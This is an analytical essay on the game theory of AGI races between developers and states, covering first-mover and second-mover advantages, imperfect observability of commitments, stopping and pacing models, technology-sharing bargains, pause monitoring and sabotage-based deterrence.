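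Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The models support this only if both governments think a catastrophe is likely or harmful enough. If they see the danger as moderate, each also has to trust the other to hold back. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the danger is small compared with the advantage of winning, which is what the two sides of the debate disagree about.

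The order of moves changes the result in most of the worked examples:

| Race | Leader commits first | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, b = 0.5, Δ = 0.3 | Leader wins; survival 0.6 | Stronger team wins; survival anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| The same race, Δ = 0.1 | Leader concedes; survival 0.9 | Stronger team wins; survival anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Currie's simple model, b = 0.3, Δ = 1.8 | Leader concedes; survival about 0.64 | Stronger side wins; survival 0.25 or less |
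| Speed-and-safety grid, losing worth 75 | Leader wins at medium speed and follower spends nothing; survival 0.78 | No pure equilibrium; weaker side spends 47% of the time and wins 31%; average survival 0.83 |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 1 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |
| The same model, c = 2 | Both keep to the baseline | Both keep to the baseline, or both accelerate |

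## Does the stronger side gain by moving first?

In nearly all the sequential races above, the stronger side commits first. But a developer that is ahead could instead wait to see how fast its rival goes, then go just fast enough to win. Economists who study contests, in which people spend effort to win a prize, often find that the stronger side does better by waiting.

### When the strongest bidder goes last

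Konrad and Leininger (2005), in *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, study an auction in which some bidders bid early and the rest see those bids before bidding. Take the two bidders from the earlier example, who value the prize at 10 and 6. The late bidder wins a tie with an early bidder, unless winning at that price would bring it no profit.

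If the stronger bidder goes last, backward induction takes three steps:

1. The stronger bidder will match any bid below 10, because it still makes a profit.
2. The weaker bidder would never bid more than 6, so it loses whatever it bids. It has to pay its bid even when it loses, so it bids nothing.
3. The stronger bidder also bids nothing, wins the tie and makes a profit of 10.

If the stronger bidder goes first, it has to bid 6 to keep its rival out, which leaves it a profit of 4. It expects the same profit when both bid at once and use mixed strategies, so going first gains it nothing. Going last raises its profit by 6. The weaker bidder expects no profit in any of these cases.

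If the strongest bidder bids late, it competes only with others who bid late, because in equilibrium the early bidders drop out. Suppose a third bidder values the prize at 5. If the second-strongest bids early and the other two bid late, the strongest expects a profit of 5. If both rivals bid early, it gets the full 10.

Konrad and Leininger then let the bidders choose in advance whether to bid early or late. Bidding late is never worse for the strongest bidder, and it is better whenever the second-strongest might bid early. The others expect to gain nothing either way, so they don't care when they bid. Even a tiny payment for bidding early, perhaps from the strongest bidder, would persuade them to go first.

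### The race with the weaker side first

The same logic applies to the race modeled by Armstrong and his co-authors, except that the weaker side in their model cares about what happens after it loses. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, keeps their payoffs but reverses the order of moves.

Suppose the weaker side commits first, to a safety level w. The stronger side can win with safety w + Δ, or with total safety if w + Δ is above 1. Losing would give it only (1 − b)w, so it always chooses to win. The weaker side can therefore only influence how safe the winner is. It gets a share 1 − b of the value of the stronger side's AI, so it wants the stronger side to be as careful as possible. It therefore chooses total safety itself, though any level from 1 − Δ upwards works equally well. The stronger side then wins with total safety, however small its lead.

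The three orders of play compare as follows when enmity is 0.5. The simultaneous rows use the published equilibrium, which is the best of the possible equilibria.

| Gap Δ | Who commits first | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stronger side | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Neither | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Weaker side | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
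| 0.1 | Stronger side, which concedes | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | Weaker side | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the stronger side commits first, its rival knows what it has to beat, and the stronger side has to sacrifice safety to stay out of reach. If the stronger side waits, the weaker side knows that any cut in its own safety will only make the stronger side cut too.

At a gap of 0.3, both sides prefer the weaker side to go first, so they should be able to agree on the order. At a gap of 0.1, each side wants the other to commit first. The stronger side would concede if it had to go first, so the weaker side gets 0.9 by waiting and only 0.5 by committing. If both wait, they end up choosing at the same time, and survival falls to 0.2.

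The speed-and-safety grid gives a similar result. When losing is worth 75, a weaker side that commits first does best by having no AGI programme. The stronger side then goes slowly with high safety and gets 75 instead of 65. The weaker side gets 63.75 instead of 58.5, and the chance of survival rises from 0.78 to 0.85. In Currie's simple model, reversing the order raises the chance of survival only from 64 to about 65 per cent, but the stronger side wins instead of conceding.

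The result depends on the weaker side getting something from its rival's success. At b = 1, the weaker side gets nothing, whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose total safety. If b is above 1, it would prefer a disaster to losing, so it would forgo all precautions to force the stronger side down to a safety level of Δ.

### When effort only improves the odds

In the auction and in both races, a side that does slightly more than its rival is certain to win. Economists also study contests in which effort works more like buying lottery tickets. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort by the stronger side counts as 1.5 units by the weaker side. Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, gives formulas for this kind of contest, which produce these numbers:

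| Who commits first | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 24 | 60% | 36 | 16 |
| Stronger side | 37.5 | 18.75 | 75% | 37.5 | 6.25 |
| Weaker side | 22.2 | 16.7 | 67% | 44.4 | 16.7 |

The stronger side gains a little by committing first instead of choosing at the same time, but it gains much more by going second. If it goes first, it works hard to discourage its rival. If the weaker side goes first, it limits its effort to 16.7 to avoid provoking a strong response, the stronger side responds with 22.2, and both save effort. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, finds more generally that a favourite that commits first exerts more effort than it would under simultaneous choice, while an underdog that does so exerts less.

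If the two sides can choose when to move, they agree that the weaker one should go first. Wolfgang Leininger proved this in 1993, and *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises the result. Total spending is also lower than when both move simultaneously, falling from 48 to about 39 in the example.

Going first can still help if it makes the other side give up. *Preemptive Behavior in Sequential-Move Tournaments with Heterogeneous Agents* (Jost and Kräkel, 2004) studies a tournament in which performance is effort plus luck. A first mover can pre-empt its rival by working so hard that the rival stops trying, but only if luck has a limited range or even the rival's first bit of effort is a burden. In the paper's worked case, the extra reward for winning must also exceed a minimum, which quadruples when the range of luck doubles. As the reward grows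 very large, only a clear favourite will pre-empt. When the first mover doesn't pre-empt, the second mover may work harder and do better, sometimes even if it is less able. An AGI race has an enormous prize and a lot of luck, so a narrow lead looks like a poor basis for pre-emption.

### When nobody knows who is stronger

The weaker side will volunteer to go first only if it knows that it is weaker. In *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2024) study all-pay auctions in which each contestant knows only its own ability. They prove that later movers always expect a higher payoff than earlier ones.

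Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bid lowers the bidder's payoff by the size of the bid divided by the bidder's ability, win or lose. The second mover matches a bid of b if its ability is above b, so the first mover wins with probability b. But bidding b lowers the first mover's payoff by at least b, so it does best to bid nothing, and the second mover wins with a bid of zero. If they bid at the same time, each has an expected payoff of 1/4.

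If contestants choose their timing before they learn their abilities, they all choose the last period, and the contest becomes simultaneous. In the example, this cuts their combined payoff from 1 to 1/2. Two AI developers that don't know who is ahead might likewise each wait for the other to commit.

The highest effort in a contest also tends to be lower when players move one after another than when they move at the same time. Jian, Li and Liu (2016) found this both in theory and in an experiment in *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions*. Lower peak effort would be welcome in a race where more effort means more haste.

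Waiting can also reveal who is weaker. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven study a game in which two players, each knowing only their own strength, can fight, flee or keep waiting. When scaring off an opponent brings a moderate extra reward, weaker players flee before stronger ones fight. Their experiment supports the main predictions.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments only partly support the idea that a strong first mover makes its rival give up. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than they would in a simultaneous equilibrium, and that underdogs often chose the best response. But the contestants used up more of the prize's value overall.

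Fonseca ran 30 rounds of a lottery-style contest for a prize of 200, with three sessions of ten people for each version. In the unequal versions, each unit bid gave the stronger player seven tickets and the weaker player three. In theory, a stronger player who goes first should bid 86, and the weaker one should bid nothing. In the last ten rounds, stronger players who went first bid only 64 on average, about the same as the 62 they bid when both players moved at once. In 66 of 150 cases, the first mover bid between 60 and 100 and the weaker player bid close to zero. But many other weaker players responded with very large bids.

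Going first raised the stronger player's expected profit from about 74 to 83, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment didn't include a version in which the weaker player went first. According to the same formulas, the stronger player should earn 123 by going second, 114 by going first and 98 when both move at the same time.

In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) tested economist Toomas Hinnosaar's prediction that earlier movers do better in lottery-style contests among three or more equal players. In their experiment, 333 students played 25 rounds in groups of three for a prize of 240. When the players moved one at a time, theory predicted that the first, second and third movers would invest 86, 63 and 40. In the last five rounds, they invested 60, 53 and 69 on average. Later movers responded aggressively to large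 investments, and first movers learned to hold back. Theory also predicted that adding stages would raise total investment, but it fell.

These players risked small sums, and nobody's choice could cause a disaster for the whole group. Still, the results give a front-runner reason to doubt that an early show of strength will make its rivals withdraw. They don't establish that moving last would work as well for the stronger player as the theory predicts, because it might also respond more aggressively than it needs to.

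### Why the front-runner may have to go first anyway

The stronger side may not be able to wait. Large data centres take a long time to build, and a big training run ties up computing power for months. A developer at the frontier has to start these projects before it knows what its rivals will do. Deng and colleagues note that budgets and planning often force firms to fix the intensity of a research project before they see results, and that firms can't easily adjust it later. Fonseca also thinks it reasonable to expect an established firm to move first in developing a new product line.

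But a front-runner that has committed to its data centres can still decide late how long to test a finished system. It may therefore choose its computing power first and its safety level last.

A small change to the race of Armstrong and his co-authors shows how much this matters. Suppose the stronger side commits first to safety s, but can still give up an amount r if it sees a challenge. To win, the weaker side now has to go below s − r − Δ, so it accepts losing when

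s ≤ (Δ + r)/b.

Being able to cut safety in response helps the stronger side exactly as much as an equal increase in its lead. With b = 0.5, the stronger side can plan for total safety if it leads by 0.3 and could still cut safety by 0.2, or if it leads by 0.1 and could cut safety by 0.4. It never has to make these cuts if the weaker side predicts them correctly.

Which order of moves fits therefore depends on whether the stronger side can still respond before AGI arrives. Suppose a front-runner plans a year of testing. If it learns of a challenge six months before the end, it can save up to six months by releasing its system at once. If it learns a week before the end, it can save only a week, so its earlier choice is effectively final. In that case, the model in which the stronger side commits first, with its limit of Δ/b, fits better.

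## What if the follower cannot see the leader's choice, or the leader can change it?

A leader gains from moving first only if the follower knows what the leader has chosen and the leader can't reverse the choice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace both conditions to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a commitment must be irreversible and must be reliably communicated to the rival. Both conditions are doubtful in a race to AGI, where developers keep much of their work secret and can change their plans from month to month.

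### A slightly unreliable view

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) kept the order of moves but made the follower's view of the first move slightly unreliable, and the first mover's advantage disappeared. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives a version with two firms in a market. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

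| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds its ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the University of Pisa's game of up, down, left and right, except for constants added to the payoffs. With these payoffs, the leader gets 1 if both players choose at the same time and 2 if it visibly commits to producing a lot.

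Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is then the one from simultaneous choice, where the follower holds its ground whatever the report and the leader gets 1. Producing a lot can't be the leader's equilibrium choice, because the follower would know it in advance, treat a report of moderate output as an error, and cut back anyway. The leader would then do better to produce a moderate amount, which would give it 3 instead of 2. The argument works however small the chance of error.

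According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, the effect is the same if checking the leader's choice slightly lowers the follower's payoff. A follower that is sure what the leader will do won't check, and if the follower won't check, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With 1 per cent errors, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time and a moderate amount 1 per cent of the time. A report of moderate output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously. After such a report, the follower holds its ground about 51 per cent of the time, which is just enough to keep the leader from choosing moderate output more often. The leader's expected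 payoff is 1.99, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of this result to games with many players. Except for special payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory for choosing between equilibria, which selects the one close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag are less confident that players would reach that equilibrium. They model players who learn from experience, and most of the learning processes they study can lead to the outcome where the leader has no advantage. In one class of processes, where players occasionally choose at random, this is the only long-run outcome if the population is large enough. When players make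 these random choices 1 per cent of the time, a population of more than 100 is enough.

Huck and Müller's experiment supports Van Damme and Hurkens. Twenty leaders played a similar game for five rounds, each time with a new partner. With 1 per cent errors, the number who chose the commitment rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 per cent errors, it rose from 7 to 14. The final number was also 14 in a version with no errors, where Huck and Müller think some players had become bored.

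Bagwell's argument also requires the follower to be certain of the leader's choice before it looks. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, point out that real followers rarely are. Any doubt about a leader's aims or rationality makes its actions worth watching, and this can restore the value of commitment. In their example, the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. A leader that breaks its commitment gains 3 if the follower sees nothing and loses 1 if the follower sees the choice. Keeping the commitment is therefore an equilibrium if p is at least 3/4. This example seems to describe AI developers better than Bagwell's game does, since a rival's spies, suppliers and former employees may reveal a plan or miss it entirely.

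### Poor visibility in a race

The speed-and-safety grid, with losing worth 75, shows what a mixed commitment might look like in a race. When the follower sees the leader's choice clearly, the leader chooses medium speed and high safety, and the follower stays idle. If the follower's information about the leader's speed is instead wrong 5 per cent of the time, then in the equilibrium closest to the original one, the leader goes slowly about 9 per cent of the time. The follower races about half the time when it hears that the leader is slow. The leader's expected payoff is still 65, and average survival rises from 0.78 to 0.79.

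Secrecy does more harm when the leader wants to concede. Conceding works only if the follower believes the leader's promise not to retake the lead, and a follower that can't see the leader's safety level can't tell whether the leader has kept that promise. In the race modeled by Armstrong and his co-authors, with enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, a suspicious follower will cut its own safety. The outcome is then the same as in the simultaneous race, where the probability of survival is at most 0.2 instead of 0.9.

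### The temptation to relax

The leader may not stick to its choice, even if the follower can see it. Once the follower in the grid gives up, the leader would rather slow down from medium speed, as it would if both sides chose at once. If the follower can restart its programme, the race then reopens. A follower that expects the leader to slow down has less reason to give up.

A promise to stay at medium speed doesn't solve this, because the leader can break it without penalty. Buying the computing power in advance does change the leader's payoffs. In Dixit's market, capacity that the firm had already built removed the temptation to cut output, but in the grid it removes only part of the temptation to slow down. Once the leader has spent 5 on computing power for medium speed, slowing down no longer saves money, but it still makes AGI safer. The leader would get 72 by slowing down and 65 by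 keeping its speed.

The investment can still deter the follower if the leader keeps the spare computing power in reserve. If the follower starts racing at slow speed while the leader is going slowly, the leader can return to medium speed at no extra cost. It would do so because winning at medium speed gives it 65, while losing at slow speed gives it 50.75. To win, the follower would therefore have to race at medium speed, which is worth only 55 to it, compared with 63.75 for staying idle. The follower therefore stays idle and the leader can go slowly, which raises the probability of survival to 0.85 and leaves both sides better off than when the leader commits to medium speed.

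This depends on the leader noticing the challenge in time. A leader that had only promised to buy computing power if challenged would have the same reason to respond, but might not be able to build the data centres before the follower finished.

Data centres limit a leader's options but don't fix its exact speed. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders that can commit only to a set of actions and then choose one from it. If the available sets divide the leader's options into separate ranges, its payoff lies between its payoffs under simultaneous choice and full commitment. With other kinds of sets, partial commitment can leave the leader worse off than in the worst simultaneous equilibrium.

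### When stopping is permanent

A developer may also want to commit to stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier creates a risk of disaster, and that risk ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Backward induction then puts a ceiling on the frontier:

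1. If one firm has stopped, the other continues until the risk from another small step is as large as the percentage gain in profit.
2. At some level of technology, a firm whose rival had just stopped beside it would stop too.
3. Either firm can therefore stop at that level, knowing that the other will follow at once. Each prefers this to continuing together, so neither goes further.

The floor is the level where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this model, a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a further step, so competition can't make the frontier stop at a lower level.

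In one of the paper's examples, a step forward increases both the prize a firm competes for and its share of that prize. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology. When the firms are level, winning a larger share adds another 0.5. The risk starts at 0.2 per unit and grows by about half with each further unit. Their formulas give the figures below. The paper doesn't calculate the first row, which shows where the two firms would stop if they had to move together and could agree on a common limit.

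| Stopping point | Technology level | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best common limit for both firms | 1.0 | 78% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 56% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 22% |

Perfect visibility therefore prevents an endless race, but it still allows a very dangerous one. Neither firm gains share when both advance together, but each could gain share by taking one more step alone. That incentive keeps them racing long after they would have agreed to stop.

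One equilibrium works like a leader-follower model. The firm that stops first works out how far the other would continue after each possible stopping point, then picks the point that is best for itself. In the example, both firms go all the way to the ceiling. If market share depended much more strongly on technology, the first firm would stop earlier and the second would go somewhat further, but not as far as the ceiling, because a firm well ahead of a stopped rival already has most of the market and has less to gain from another step. The firm that stops second always does at least as well as the first.

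### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If there is a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the risk of disaster continues.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. If we take their unit of time as a year, the race would cause a disaster within one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent, and the firms discount future profit at 10 per cent. In years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7.

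With perfect visibility, both firms stop at once. If news of a stop takes a year on average, stopping first is still worth 4.7. With an average delay of 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, although equilibria where both stop also remain. The threshold is this high only because racing is so dangerous. If the annual risk rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be seven years.

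With shorter delays, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains ground until it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore go past the ceiling, each waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay once the delay is short enough.

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a small amount of madness to the model, in which each firm is either rational or a type that races forever whatever happens. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones of trust:

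| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may never stop |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first and wait for the rival to notice. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on. This limits how often two rational firms race forever. If the chance that a firm is rational is 50 per cent, two rational firms race forever at most 4 per cent of the time.

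At the lower annual risk rate of 0.6, the middle zone disappears, and firms race to ruin in every equilibrium unless the chance that a rival is rational is at least 38 per cent. A firm gains less from stopping when the race is less deadly, so it needs more confidence in its rival before it will stop.

Faster news can also make things worse. Suppose the danger is back at its original level and each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, rational firms can stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the average delay is below about seven months.

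### When firms can change speed at any time

The argument for a ceiling fails if a firm that has stopped can start again. Threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling, but could also persuade both firms to stop well below it. Fudenberg and Koh model reversible choices in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the safety threshold rises steadily. A firm can move at any speed from zero to a maximum that is faster than the threshold rises. If the frontier is above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

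Neither firm commits here, but the firm that is ahead has to plan around the reply of the one behind, much as the leader does in the one-shot race. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the *pacing profile*, the firm behind races until it catches up. Its progress raises its profit without adding risk, because the other firm sets the frontier. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both move forward at the threshold's speed.

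The firm ahead predicts all this and decides how far to go before it lets its rival catch up. For every distance d above the threshold, it compares two payoffs. R(d) is what it gets by racing forever from that point. C(d) is what it gets by pausing there until the threshold or its rival arrives, and then following the pacing profile. If it is now at distance D, the value of its best plan is

R(D) + the largest value of w(d) × (C(d) − R(d)),

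or just R(D) if no pause is better than racing. The weight w(d) allows for the discounting, profit growth and risk on the way to d.

If the risk is the same at every distance, the best choice for the firm ahead is either to slow down immediately or to race forever. If risk grows with distance, the best choice may also be to race a little further and then pause, because a short run near the threshold is fairly safe.

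The following figures use values from one of the paper's examples, rescaled so that time is in years. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. The threshold moves at half of full speed, the discount rate is 30 per cent a year, and being above the threshold carries a constant 9 per cent annual risk. One firm is at the threshold, one year ahead of its rival.

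| Firm ahead | Firm behind | Payoff to the firm ahead, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | Races but never catches up | 3.45 |
| Slows to the threshold's speed | Catches up, then slows too | 3.70 |
| Slows until the other catches up, then races | Races throughout | 3.40 |

Slowing down is worthwhile only if the other firm will also slow down once it catches up. In the one-shot race, the leader uses the follower's reply once, to find the edge of the set of choices that deter the follower. Here the firm ahead uses that reply again whenever the gap or the distance from the threshold changes. The indifference point that matters is where the firm ahead is equally happy to slow down or race on, because it isn't trying to make the other firm give up.

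With a lead of more than about 2.9 years, the firm ahead in this example would race forever instead of slowing down. A wide gap has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, because a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win. In this example the race has no end, and a lead earns extra profit every year, which the firm would give up by slowing down.

A pause also has to come early enough. In the pacing profile, two firms that are level and above the threshold pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise they race forever.

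### Racing, pacing or both

Whether the pacing profile is an equilibrium depends on the risk and three other numbers: g, the threshold's speed as a share of full speed; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

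| Annual risk | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Pacing only |

A firm that paces gives up a fraction 1 − g of full speed. If both firms pace, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and if the risk is smaller than that loss, both are better off racing. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the risk is larger than (1 − g)α, a firm on the threshold with a lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between these two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

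The pacing profile needs no binding promise, because each firm's plan is a best response from every position, including positions the firms would never reach by following it. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that once the firm ahead starts waiting, it prefers to keep waiting until its rival catches up. This restraint is more credible than a promise to go slowly that the leader would want to break.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. When the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, and it works if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

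### Hidden progress

All of this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps its new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them. Only deployed models earn profit, create risk and reveal the firm's progress to its rival. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can therefore race for the length of the delay before its rival can see it, and the rival can't undo the lead it gains.

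In the example with a 9 per cent risk, their formula implies that pacing can last if the delay is no longer than about six years. With a 6 per cent risk, the limit is between ten and eleven months. Pacing can last at any delay if the risk is above 10 per cent, but it can't last at all if the risk is below 5 per cent. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. This would help most when the danger is just above the lower cutoff, where even a short period of hidden progress can make cheating worthwhile.

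A short delay in seeing a rival's move does less damage in the pacing model than a small error in observing it does in Bagwell's game when players use pure strategies. Bagwell's follower must act on one unreliable report, whereas a firm in the pacing model eventually learns exactly what its rival did and can still respond. A brief secret advantage may therefore not be worth the race that follows.

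## What can a follower do besides race or lose?

Up to now, the follower has had to choose between racing and losing. A real follower could also strike a bargain, sabotage the leader's project or copy its technology. To win undisturbed, the leader must then make losing at least as good for the follower as the best of all its alternatives:

losing payoff ≥ the largest of (racing payoff, sabotage payoff, and so on).

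A new option on the right can remove some of the leader's choices from the deterring set but can never add any. The set grows only if something raises the losing payoff. A follower can sometimes raise it alone. According to a RAND paper on resilience, lasting advantage depends less on how a country develops its models than on how it deploys them. If so, the loser of the race could still compete for that advantage. More often, the leader has to offer a deal to raise the losing payoff.

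### Paying the follower to hold back

In the race of Armstrong and his co-authors, with enmity b = 0.5 and a gap Δ = 0.3, the leader can deter the follower only with a safety level of 0.6 or less. Suppose it could also promise the follower a share t of its own gain. The follower's payoff from losing becomes (1 − b + t)s, and it stays behind if

(b − t)s ≤ Δ.

With t = 0.2, the leader can deter the follower even while being totally safe. The leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the follower's from 0.3 to 0.7, and the probability of survival from 0.6 to 1. The windfall clauses that Tan discusses would work the same way, by making the winner share its prize.

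But once the leader has AGI, it has no reason to pay, and a follower that expects this won't hold back. If the leader pays in advance, the follower can take the money and race anyway.

### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a bargain that needs no outside enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to be public.

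Two states do research in rounds. A round of research costs 1, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. A state keeps the whole benefit of a discovery unless the other state has it too, in which case they split the benefit. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner collects a benefit in every round and the loser takes a loss.

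Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final discovery to itself. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, both go back to racing. The follower gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both also face fewer accidents, because the follower uses only what the leader has already tried.

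Regular payments can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays in money, it pulls further ahead with every discovery, until the follower is so far behind that it would give up even without payment. The leader can then stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing just before that point, and a leader that foresees the follower's move will stop paying even earlier. By backward induction, the deal collapses at the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Payments can still work in some cases, including some where sharing doesn't. For example, if discoveries are rare, the point when payments would stop may be too far off to matter.

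The gap has to suit both sides. In one of the draft's examples, a round of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning.

| Leader's head start | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | would share | would rather race | race |
| 2 discoveries | would share | would hold back | bargain |
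| 3 or more | would rather race | would hold back | race |

At a gap of 1, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader will probably win anyway, and it would lose half of a discovery's benefit by sharing it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a follower with no chance of winning would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind drops out even without a deal. If they are worth too much, no bargain holds at any gap.

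Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. If losing were only as bad as winning is good, the leader in the example wouldn't share at any gap, because it wouldn't fear a race enough. The bargain also reverses the leader's aim in the earlier models, which was to keep the follower out by making a challenge unattractive. Here, the leader keeps its side of the bargain because the follower can still challenge it.

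The deal can hold even when one side can't fully observe the other. In one extension, the follower can do research in secret, and only an accident would reveal it. The deal still holds for some parameter values, because the follower would have to fund its own research but gets the leader's technology free. In another, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit of technology on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck in the leader's research can then end the deal, because the follower can't tell whether the leader has nothing new to share or is cheating.

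The main historical case is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several countries that could have built a bomb within about a decade insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology before they would join, which fits the Goldilocks pattern. The evidence on the treaty's effects is mixed. Some studies reviewed in the draft find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. The same trade looks harder in AI because a method that improves ordinary AI may also bring AGI closer, whereas inspectors can tell a power station from a warhead.

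A mutual pause is another kind of deal, and Gan works out how much monitoring it needs. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if its rival notices too late, and 1 if the rival notices in time to restart. Cheating therefore brings no gain once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project by the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it began at the start, and less than six if it began two years later. As the pause goes on, inspectors have to find such a project sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive and eventually not worth the cost.

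A leader may also share without any deal. *Share to Scare* (Jansen 2026) studies firms that can't stop rivals from imitating what they reveal. Sharing an efficient technology makes the rival tougher, but the rival also learns that the firm is stronger than expected. The incentive to share is strongest for technologies of intermediate quality. An AI developer that publishes a result might likewise both help and discourage a rival.

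### When haste provokes an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. The attacks on North Korea's programme did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

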